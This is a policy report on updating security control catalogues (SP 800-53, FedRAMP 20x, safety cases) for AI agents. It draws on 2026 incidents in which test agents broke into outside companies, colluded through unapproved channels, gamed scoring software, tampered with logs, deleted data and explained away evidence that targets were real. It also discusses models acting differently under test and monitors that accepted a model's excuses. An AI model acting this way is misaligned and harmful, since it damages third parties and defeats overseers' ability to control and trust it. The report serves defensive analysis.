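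However, each method has a weakness that a more capable model could make worse. Asking a model whether a transcript is a test gives a useful upper limit on its awareness, because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. But this works only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified. Reading internal signals avoids relying on the model's answers, but outside assessors usually can't do that with commercial models. Monitoring real use is the most realistic check, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening.

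A better method also helps only the organisations that use it. Equipment for testing cars on the road existed for years before regulators required its use. A company that buys an AI agent today can follow SP 800-53 fully without asking whether the agent behaves differently in tests, and the vendor has little reason to mention it.

The reply is right about what needs to improve, but wrong that catalogues can stay as they are. An enhancement to SA-11 could require developers to run important behavioural tests with and without signs that they are tests, and to report the difference in results to customers. An assessor could check that the developer ran both versions, look at the results, and repeat a few of the tests. If the difference were large, the customer would know not to rely on the agent's good behaviour and could cut its permissions. The comparison would have revealed the drop from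 34% to 7%, but it wouldn't work on a model that recognised both versions as tests.

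## Case reports: the 2026 break-ins by AI agents and the guidance that followed

In 2026, some AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during security tests because they mistook those systems for part of the test. Three US agencies responded with a set of recommended practices. For each failure, we can ask whether a catalogue already had a control against it.

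### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through a channel OpenAI hadn't approved. Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated the incident with METR.

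Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages in total and puts the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face at 700. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

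OpenAI first said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, The Decoder reported. The investigators concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. Storing the solutions somewhere safer would remove the first reason for a break-in, but any test with an automatic scorer could give agents the second.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Of the transcripts they examined, 7% were fake, so the record of what the agents did is partly unreliable.

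### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and announced three break-ins on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts the first review had missed.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic says an outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

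| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Couldn't abort its task, then broke into outside systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database |
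| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs. It now thinks the models also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly.

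The best evidence for this comes from reruns in which Anthropic restarted models partway through the incidents and changed what they could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop in the actual incident may have been luck.

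The revised explanation is more believable than the first because it is worse for Anthropic, which sells models and would presumably rather blame a network setting.

### Sorting the failures

The table compares nine contributing failures with SP 800-53 as it stood before the break-in at Hugging Face. "Not applied" means a control already covered the missing safeguard. "Assumes a person" means a control has the right purpose but was written with a human attacker or employee in mind. "None" means no control addresses the failure. SP 800-53 probably didn't bind either company's test environments, so the table shows what the catalogue covered rather than which rules the companies broke.

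| Failure | Company | Closest control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test environment had an open internet connection | Anthropic | SC-7(5), traffic blocked unless approved | Not applied |
| Company and supplier misunderstood each other about the connection | Anthropic | SA-9, duties of outside providers | Not applied |
| Agents reached the internet from their sandboxes | OpenAI | SC-7, protection of network boundaries | Not applied |
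| Agents in separate sandboxes could exchange messages | OpenAI | AC-4, information flow | Not applied |
| Staff didn't notice the attacks in time to prevent them | Both | AC-2(12), atypical use of accounts | Assumes a person |
| Prompts didn't say which systems were off limits | Anthropic | PL-4, rules of behaviour | Assumes a person |
| A model couldn't abandon its task | Anthropic | IR-6, reporting suspected incidents | Assumes a person |
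| Hundreds of agents cooperated without instructions to do so | OpenAI | AC-5, separation of duties | None |
| Models explained away evidence that their targets were real | Anthropic | – | None |

Anthropic's open connection is the clearest case of a control that was not applied. The company believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. TechSpot reports that Anthropic called this a "failure of operational security".

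The OpenAI case is less certain. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack Hugging Face, but agents this good at hacking might have escaped from a better sandbox too. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that cybersecurity experts thought the companies' test environments lacked technical controls and outside monitoring, so the companies had at least a good deal of ordinary security work left to do. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that both companies had a containment problem and that the outcome still depends on security principles from three decades ago. McKerchar's employer, Sophos, sells security products, but Anthropic's account supports the argument.

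AC-2(12) assumes that the user is a person. NIST's explanation gives the example of someone logging in at an unusual time or from an unusual place, but an agent has no usual hours. In a hacking test, an agent is also supposed to break into machines, so the normal warning signs are of little use. Monitoring could still have worked if it had checked where the traffic was going instead of how suspicious it looked.

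In SP 800-53, PL-4 requires an organisation to give people rules of behaviour and get a signed acknowledgement, and IR-6 requires staff to report suspected incidents. A human tester who suspected that a target was real could phone the client and ask. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and went on to break into outside systems. A way for an agent to stop and call a person would be easy to build, but no control in the catalogue clearly requires one.

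AC-5 in NIST SP 800-53 splits a sensitive job between people so that nobody can abuse it alone, and NIST acknowledges that this works only if they don't collude. SP 800-53 has no control for checking whether agents meant to work separately have started working together.

The objection that AC-4 would have been enough holds for agents that have no reason to communicate, since agents that can't exchange messages can't cooperate. But companies increasingly run teams of agents that have to talk to each other. A control for those teams would have to leave the channel open and address what the agents use it for.

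Biased reasoning is harder to turn into a control. SP 800-53 limits what a system can do rather than how it reasons, and strict isolation makes the reasoning matter less. Anthropic argues that its models should still behave well when other protections fail. In a simulation that recreated an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear what they would do on a real system.

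Another incident shows why isolation isn't enough. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. SC-7(5) allows approved traffic, so an organisation that gives a model such access depends much more on the controls in the second and third groups.

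The split of four, three and two depends on how the failures are divided. Counting the two OpenAI sandbox failures as one, for example, would change it. But only a strange division would make missing controls the main cause of the Anthropic incidents, since closing one connection would have prevented all four.

### What counts as a control incident

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026, 101 days after the start of the Hugging Face incident. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

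NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. ("Control" in "control incident" means keeping an agent within its limits, not an entry in a catalogue.) An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an outsider hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the action as instructed.

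The response to an incident depends on whether an attacker gave the agent its commands. If one did, the response team can block the attacker and remove the commands. Otherwise, the cause lies in the model, its training or the way someone set up the task, and restarting the same agent on the same task may produce the same incident.

Earlier federal definitions mostly treated AI as the target of an incident. For a 2024 exercise, CISA used a definition centred on threats to the AI system and systems connected to it, SecurityWeek reported. The new definition treats the agent as the source of the incident. It also covers events outside computer security, such as unauthorised payments and movements of machinery.

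Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objects that neither company's models would have hacked anything without prompting. But the criterion in the definition is whether anyone directed the particular action. OpenAI told its agents to do hacking exercises, not to attack Hugging Face.

Opus 4.7 is a harder case. Anthropic told it to break into a company with a certain name, it found a real company with that name, and the prompt didn't rule out real companies. Arguably, it did roughly what the prompt asked. The agencies' definition probably still covers the attack, because it includes implicit limits, and a security test implicitly excludes strangers' systems. Two assessors could disagree about that, though, and vaguer instructions would leave more room for disagreement.

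The definition has already lost some precision in the NSA's summary. NSA (2026) describes control incidents as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, but the joint text does not require an incident to affect anyone outside the organisation. If an agent only switched off the monitoring in its own sandbox, that would be an incident under the joint definition but arguably not under the NSA's summary.

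A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. A security test with an accidentally open internet connection would be an example, even if the model solved the exercise without using the connection.

### Where the technical practices come from

The ten practices run from preparation to public reporting. The first, on technical controls, contains ten recommendations. Most of these cite outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose current version dates from February 2024.

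| Item | Recommendation | Outcomes cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Give agents only the access their tasks need | PR.AA-05 |
| 1.2 | Use environments once and keep agents to intended channels | PR.IR-01 |
| 1.3 | Tell agents the scope and limits of the task | None |
| 1.4 | Restrict ways to persist, communicate unnoticed or copy model weights | ID.RA-05, PR.IR-01 |
| 1.5 | Limit network access, ideally to approved addresses | PR.IR-01 |
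| 1.6 | Write a policy with automatic responses to defined scenarios | None (cites NIST's incident response guide) |
| 1.7 | Be able to stop agents quickly | RS.MI-01 |
| 1.8 | Expect agents to find and exploit flaws | ID.RA-05, ID.RA-06 |
| 1.9 | Test the safeguards before relying on them | ID.IM-02 |
| 1.10 | Follow good engineering practice | PR.DS-01, PR.PS-06 |

Eight of the ten therefore build on outcomes that NIST wrote more than two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is decent evidence that general requirements can anticipate new abilities, but it is weaker than the citations make it look. PR.IR-01, which three of the items cite, calls for organisations to protect networks and environments from unauthorised access and use. That obviously covers an open internet connection. A reader in June 2026 would have been much less likely to conclude that test agents must be unable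 to leave each other messages, whereas the agencies already knew about the message board when they chose the citation.

Item 1.3 is the only item that cites nothing. It addresses a specific failure, since none of Anthropic's four prompts specified which systems the model could attack. The idea is old, because PL-4 already requires written rules for people, but the framework has no obvious outcome for it. The reruns of Opus 4.7 suggest that clearer limits would help with some models. But this is one of the weakest safeguards on the list, because it works only if the model follows its instructions.

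Item 1.4 tells organisations to pay particular attention to channels for copying model weights or running a model unmonitored. None of the nine failures above involved copied weights, so the agencies addressed this hazard without waiting for a major incident, presumably with replication tests in mind. The recommendation helps organisations that keep their weights secret.

Item 1.8 is the biggest change in outlook. The agencies want companies to set up security on the assumption that their own agents will frequently find and use whatever weaknesses exist. Companies normally give their own software some trust and are suspicious mainly of outsiders.

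Johnson reports that the guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to watch the models under test. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that companies do almost exactly that, because people can't read so much data. Anthropic's tests after its incidents show the danger. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors did catch this kind of behaviour reliably.

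These practices are only advice. They came out about as long after the break-ins as IA-13, NIST's control on identity providers, did after the Microsoft email breach, and hardly anyone has to implement IA-13 either. The practices could still have more influence than IA-13, because only a handful of companies train the most capable agents and several of them had just had embarrassing incidents.

### What people had raised in May

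NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, less than two months before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) told participants that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for AI to become part of existing incident response.

Some of the talks came close to describing what happened next. According to the abstracts published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, warned that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their response plans. Saul (2026) advised teams to list the accounts and keys that software uses, and to decide before an incident what they could isolate without stopping the business. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, presented a scheme from 2021 that classes "unauthorized decisions" as unintentional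 AI failures rather than intentional ones, so the idea behind "uninstructed" was at least five years old.

NIST's own guidance was further behind. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) showed that the working definition NIST shared with CISA covered AI as a victim or target. NIST had last revised SP 800-61, its incident response guide, in 2025, 13 years after the previous revision.

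In early November, NIST published IR 8621, its report on the workshop, which more than 400 people had attended. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the main areas for future work, including an update to SP 800-61, help for model developers in preparing for incidents, better monitoring and evidence collection, and clearer responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. Unclear responsibility between a developer and its supplier is very close to what went wrong at Anthropic.

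The report came out after the break-ins, so hindsight may have affected what NIST emphasised. The May slides are better evidence of what people knew beforehand. They suggest that recognising the problem wasn't the main obstacle, at least among specialists. But the published summary doesn't mention hundreds of agents organising themselves, which is also the failure that SP 800-53 addressed least.

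### How often the controls worked

Like the SolarWinds breach, these cases became public because the safeguards failed. If a firewall had stopped a similar attempt in March, it would not have made the news.

There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from environments built by the same supplier, so they are closer to four results of one mistake than to four separate cases. The 700 OpenAI agents shared a message board, so they also count as one case. Anthropic warned in July that its first three incidents were not a controlled comparison and supported only cautious conclusions.

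Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The search covered runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the figure doesn't separate runs in which a barrier held from those in which the model had an open connection and did not use it. The figure is therefore not the chance that a model attacks someone when it can. People who maintain a control catalogue would want the two kinds of run counted separately, because only runs in which a barrier held are evidence that isolation works.

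Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring about Anthropic, but the reviewer was a Claude model, and Anthropic had already seen one monitor accept a Claude model's excuses. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened across the industry over the summer. Anthropic's result and the researchers' estimate could both be right, since most escapes may have been minor and other companies may not have searched as thoroughly.

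Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, more than twice the time between the Hugging Face break-in and the federal practices. Update lag excludes those seven months because nobody had the evidence yet.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. Records of near-misses would be just as useful to the people who write controls. If companies counted the test runs that had an accidental connection, and how many of those ended without harm, catalogue keepers could start to tell how often a control had prevented harm, as opposed to the model not attempting anything harmful.

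## Update mechanisms compared

Records of near-misses would help a catalogue's maintainers see which controls to change, but the maintainers would still have to choose how to change them. They could wait for the next scheduled revision, issue a patch release or write an overlay. They could revise the catalogue in response to events, such as an incident or a model crossing a capability threshold. Or they could rewrite the controls as outcomes that software checks continuously, so that the text rarely needs to change.

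The table rates these six mechanisms on five criteria. Reach is how well a mechanism covers hazards nobody has named yet, and gaming means complying without becoming safer.

| Mechanism | Update lag | Reach | Cost of complying | Ease of audit | Openness to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled revision | Years | Good if controls are general | High but predictable | High | Moderate |
| Patch release | Weeks to publish, often no adoption date | Low | Low | High | Moderate |
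| Overlay | Over a year so far for AI | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |
| Incident trigger | Weeks or months after the harm | Low | High if rushed | Moderate | High |
| Capability threshold | Can be below zero | Low | High, but for few companies | Low | High |
| Continuous outcome checks | Short if an outcome already fits | Good | High at first | Mixed | Moderate to high |

The lags come from dated documents. The other ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried the six side by side.

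The faster mechanisms tend to cover less. NIST could write IA-13, its control on identity providers, in weeks because the control addressed one known problem. An overlay could cover more and still be quick to write, since it only has to explain how existing general controls apply to a new technology. But NIST proposed its AI overlays in August 2025 and still listed no draft 14 months later.

Incidents prompt people to act, as when OpenAI tightened its security within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face. When CISA orders agencies to deal with a dangerous flaw, FedRAMP routinely posts a notice for cloud companies, as it did in February 2026 for Cisco networking software. But updates triggered by incidents usually come only after somebody has been harmed. A company that expects stricter rules after each incident also has a reason to avoid looking for incidents or to describe them as something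 milder.

Capability thresholds can require safeguards before any harm occurs. But they cover only the abilities that a company has named and can test, and the same company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is running the largest live trial of checking outcomes continuously. Under its old path, Rev5, companies mostly described in writing how they met each SP 800-53 control. FedRAMP (2025) admits that final authorisation took more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and that little more than 350 services were authorised in 13 years.

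Long reviews didn't guarantee good decisions either. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft product for sensitive government data even though its reviewers weren't confident they could assess the product's security. The companies selling such products hire and pay the outside firms that check them.

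The government announced a new path, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. After two pilots, FedRAMP issued its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June 2026 and opened 20x to general applications in August.

The new path centres on 46 Key Security Indicators, short outcome statements grouped under ten themes. One, in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), calls for machines "appropriately configured to limit inbound and outbound network traffic". Nearly every indicator has a list of related SP 800-53 controls, though the one on executive support for security has none. The least privilege indicator is a single sentence with 52 related controls and enhancements, on subjects as varied as remote access and what happens when staff leave. The lists help a company reuse work it has already done for SP 800-53, but it meets an indicator by showing that it has achieved the outcome.

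A company with 1,000 servers could show that it limits network traffic by writing a program that reads every server's firewall settings each hour and reports any server that can reach an unapproved address. The program would keep its results, so agencies could see the trend as well as the latest figure. An independent assessor would check that the program tests the right thing. In the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when the assessor had read the program's code, but assessors were unsure how deeply they should test.

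This approach covers some of the failures in the 2026 break-ins. The traffic indicator would apply to Anthropic's open internet connection. Another indicator, optional for some services, calls for software that automatically returns machines to their intended state. Such software could remove an unapproved copy of a model within minutes if the company's inventory included the machine. But none of the 46 indicators concerns how an AI model behaves. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the first full certification in Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, went to the AI search company Perplexity. That certification is evidence about the security of Perplexity's service, not about whether its models behave differently when they recognise a test.

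### Rules that software can read

FedRAMP publishes its rules in JSON, a text format for structured data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* notes that only the JSON version is authoritative, although FedRAMP also provides a readable copy. Each rule has an identifier, the classes of service it covers, its dates, and a word such as MUST, SHOULD or MAY that shows how binding it is. A company's software can load a new release and list the changed rules that apply to the company, which someone would have to do by hand with a long PDF.

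Companies must also supply many of their own documents in JSON. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud companies, says companies need automation to keep the JSON and human-readable versions consistent. It also says the rules' chains of cross-references make them hard for a person to follow, and recommends loading the rules into a software tool.

NIST has published SP 800-53 in a machine-readable format for years, but organisations still took years to adopt Revision 5. The format makes it quicker to find out what has changed, but organisations still have to implement the changes.

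FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) lists 12 releases between 25 June and 1 December, and FedRAMP moved to monthly releases in November. Most entries fix typos or unclear wording, often after a member of the public pointed them out, but a few changes matter more. In September, FedRAMP extended a grace period for some Rev5 paperwork from January to July 2027. In October, it changed a rule on security metrics for Class B services from MUST to SHOULD, in a release it described as "typos and convenience only".

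The summary leaves out the largest change to the indicators, which FedRAMP made on 13 October when it revised the lists of related controls for 40 of the 46. It added 18 controls to the least privilege indicator alone. FedRAMP recorded these revisions only in each indicator's own history. It has reworded only one indicator since June, and changed only the word order. This stable wording is an encouraging sign that the outcomes are general enough to last, although five months is a short time. The lists of related controls still omit IA-13 and SI-2(7), which NIST added to SP 800-53 in patch releases, so a company that relies on the lists could miss both.

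### The end of the old path

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | Deadline for adopting the rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities |
| 1 January 2027 | The Consolidated Rules become mandatory for existing services, with grace periods |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that don't follow the rules lose their certification |
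| 31 December 2028 | The Consolidated Rules expire |

The first date comes from Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, and the others from FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*. Companies that already hold a Rev5 certification have longer. A-LIGN's *The FedRAMP 2026 Consolidated Rules* says these certifications stay active until at least the end of 2028 and that FedRAMP hasn't set a final date.

MeriTalk reports that FedRAMP intends to keep the rules stable until they expire, so the rules in the largest trial of a fast update mechanism should hardly change for two and a half years. If the trial works, it will be because companies can update their checks without waiting for new rules.

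### Has security improved?

There is good evidence that 20x is faster. In Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025), GSA, which runs FedRAMP, estimates that authorisation time fell from over a year to about five weeks. The full version took longer to arrive, and the first certification came more than 17 months after the announcement. By early November 2026, there were seven certifications in the entry-level Class A and one in Class C, and nearly 100 products had started the process.

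The evidence on security is much weaker. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* claims that the approach improved overall security, but gives no figures on breaches or on how quickly companies fixed flaws. FedRAMP had finished reviewing only 13 of the 26 submissions during that pilot, and it lacks good data on how widely agencies use the pilot products. A fair test would compare similar services on the two paths and count how many flaws attackers exploited in each.

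Continuous data also help only if somebody reads them, and more frequent reports probably won't help an agency that already ignores monthly ones. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, examined eight cloud systems at four federal agencies. The agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three of the systems, and they didn't always review the reports that cloud companies sent them. GAO didn't evaluate 20x and says its sample can't represent all agencies.

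The best evidence for live checking is FedRAMP's test of a simple rule, which requires every company to keep an email inbox for urgent security messages. In July 2026, FedRAMP sent a test message to every inbox. It reports that 652 services responded and ten did not, even after several reminders. Those ten now face losing their certification. An auditor who reads documents once a year could easily have accepted an address that nobody was checking. However, a prompt reply doesn't show that a company's security is good.

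Companies can game continuous checks because they design many of them. If the firewall program misses 100 forgotten servers, it can report a perfect score for the other 900. Reading the code helps assessors only if they also have an independent list of servers. And 20x still relies on outside assessors, so it doesn't by itself remove the conflict of interest that Dudley and Burke describe.

The rules can also be expensive to follow. Companies must report on their security every quarter and report the most serious incidents in Class D systems within 15 minutes. Some say they lack the resources to deal with exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replies that such companies shouldn't sell to the government, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

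### Starting from losses instead of a list

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other safety-critical industries, derives controls from the harm that an organisation wants to avoid. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. Analysts first list the losses and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Next, they ask how each action could be unsafe, for example because someone takes it too late. Finally, they look for the possible causes of each unsafe action, which suggest the controls to add.

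*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a typical AI company. One of the eight hazards it lists is that the safeguards don't match the model's actual capabilities. The corresponding requirement is that the safeguards always match or exceed those capabilities. If they fall short, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

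The analysis then considers the command that shuts down an agent. Even if every part of the system works, the safety team might give this command too late because approval is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. A useful control would set a maximum time between a warning and a shutdown, and require the company to practise shutdowns.

Neither requirement names a specific ability, so both would apply to one that nobody has seen yet. This lets STPA cover more new capabilities than a list of dangerous capabilities does. But the company still has to notice that its safeguards no longer match the model, which is harder if the model performs below its ability in tests.

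STPA's results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. They used only public information and haven't confirmed that the problems they describe occur at any company. Barrett and colleagues haven't yet fully covered systems with several AI agents. This gap matters because hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face.

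### Making the developer argue its case

Under a control catalogue, a developer that has implemented every required control can usually go ahead unless an assessor finds a fault. With a safety case, the developer must first persuade a reviewer that this particular system is safe enough.

OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The governance framework OpenAI wrote in May applied to models deployed externally, but only in some cases to those used internally, so it could miss a model still in training.

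For example, a safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't harm outside computers. It could cite as evidence three measures that OpenAI describes: the training has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A reviewer could then ask whether those models try their hardest to escape, and how much damage an agent could do in 35 seconds. If the answers are poor, the case fails, even if no catalogue mentions the problem.

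The people writing a safety case may look mainly for evidence that supports it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

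Both STPA and safety cases also need people who understand the system well enough to challenge its developer, and few such people work outside the AI companies. The results are hard to compare, because two developers can write convincing safety cases that rest on different evidence and accept different amounts of risk. Organisations assessed against AC-6 are at least held to the same requirement. These methods therefore suit the handful of companies that train the most capable models much better than the thousands that use an email agent.

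### Does drafting or adoption cause more delay?

The model of uncovered hazards can help answer this for two mechanisms with known dates. One is the scheduled revision that produced Revision 5 of SP 800-53, which reached cloud companies through FedRAMP. The other is FedRAMP's set of outcome-based rules, represented here by the part on reporting incidents. FedRAMP proposed these rules on 8 April 2026 and published the final version on 24 June, according to its site history (FedRAMP, 2026).

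The calculation uses the earlier invented figure of 1.8 hazards a year that need new text. It omits the time needed to recognise a hazard and assumes that every company complies at the last possible moment.

| | Revision 5 through FedRAMP | FedRAMP's incident rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the text | 3.7 years (half the time between revisions) | 0.2 years |
| Adoption | 3.8 years | 1.6 years |
| Hazards uncovered while waiting for the text | 6.7 | 0.4 |
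| Hazards uncovered during adoption | 6.9 | 2.9 |

Writing and adoption contribute about equally to the total for the scheduled revision, but adoption accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total for the incident rules. If FedRAMP had written the incident rules instantly, their total would have fallen only from 3.3 to 2.9. Dropping the grace period, so that everyone had to comply by 1 January 2027, would have reduced it to 1.3.

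The comparison favours FedRAMP, which was changing existing reporting rules while NIST was revising a whole catalogue. But it suggests that catalogue keepers who can already draft in a few months should work on adoption next. Adoption can be quick when the task is easy. FedRAMP proposed its inbox rule on 29 September 2025, and its *Testing Readiness* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 5 January 2026, 98 days later. Dates can also slip after the text is final. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU has revised the schedule for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems.

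### The case for slow revision

Companies need time to comply, and a rule that changes before they have finished wastes some of their work. If a company needs nine months to replace its login system and the requirement changes every six months, it will either always be behind or learn to wait for the next version. A date at the end of 2028 lets a company plan its budget and hire people.

Stable rules also make audits easier to compare than they are under AIUC-1's quarterly updates. The day after FedRAMP issued its rules, it changed a grace period so that requirements wouldn't change halfway through an assessment. New requirements apply to the first assessment started after the deadline instead of the first one completed after it.

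A stable catalogue also makes it easier to learn whether a control works. If the maintainers change 20 requirements in a year and breaches fall, nobody can tell which change helped, or whether any did.

These are strong reasons to leave general controls unchanged for years. But the catalogue's maintainers can publish advice without changing the controls, so these are much weaker reasons to make organisations wait years for advice about a hazard that has already appeared.

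### A design for one catalogue

A catalogue for organisations that run AI agents could combine a stable core with a faster annex. The figures below are suggestions.

| Part | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable core | A few dozen general controls, revised every four years | Fair. A few SP 800-53 controls reach most known attack techniques, but may not stop them |
| Fast annex | New entries monthly, binding on 1 February or 1 August after at least 90 days' notice | Fair for fixed dates, which PCI DSS and FedRAMP use. None for a binding list that changes this often |
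| Named triggers | Certain events give the keepers 30 days to publish a decision | Some. NIST has met deadlines that the White House set. Little on which triggers work best |
| Retirement dates | An annex entry lapses after two years unless the keepers renew it or move it into the core | Little. FedRAMP's rules have an expiry date, but it is still two years away |
| Live checks | Software checks the core where possible, and assessors add tests of their own | Some. FedRAMP's inbox test found ten failures. No data on breaches |

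The core would include least privilege, a block on unapproved network traffic, a complete inventory and a tested way to stop an agent. These are also the main barriers to autonomous replication inside an organisation. The annex would explain how these controls apply to current products and give their parameter values.

The catalogue's keepers would have to make a decision after a control incident, a near-miss, or the demonstration of a new ability by two independent teams. They could decide to do nothing, but would have to explain why publicly. This would introduce a deadline for recognizing new abilities.

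A fourth trigger would apply to the organisation itself. When it puts a new model into an existing agent, it would have to recheck the agent's permissions and monitoring before the new model could use them. Carlucci and colleagues point out that monitors tuned to the old model may suddenly not suit the new one. FedRAMP already has a similar rule, which requires companies to give 30 business days' notice before starting a change that introduces substantial new security risks.

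Suppose investigators report on 1 March that agents in separate sandboxes have been cooperating through a shared channel, one of the failures for which SP 800-53 had no control. The catalogue's keepers decide by 31 March to act, take comments for two weeks, and publish an annex entry on 1 May. The entry requires organisations to block channels that agents don't need and to check what agents use the others for. It becomes binding on 1 August, five months after the report. An entry published a week later would not become binding until February.

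On average, the process would take about eight months from report to binding rule. With the same 1.8 hazards a year, that would leave 1.2 uncovered, compared with 13.6 for Revision 5. If organisations needed at least a year's notice instead of 90 days, about 2.5 would be uncovered. Both figures leave out the time before anyone reports the hazard and assume organisations comply on time. The keepers would need the power to set an earlier date in an emergency.

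For evaluation awareness, the core would require the paired tests suggested earlier, with and without signs that the model is being tested. The annex would describe the current method. The evidence for this part is thin. The two-year limit would probably matter most here, because newer models may learn to recognise an old method.
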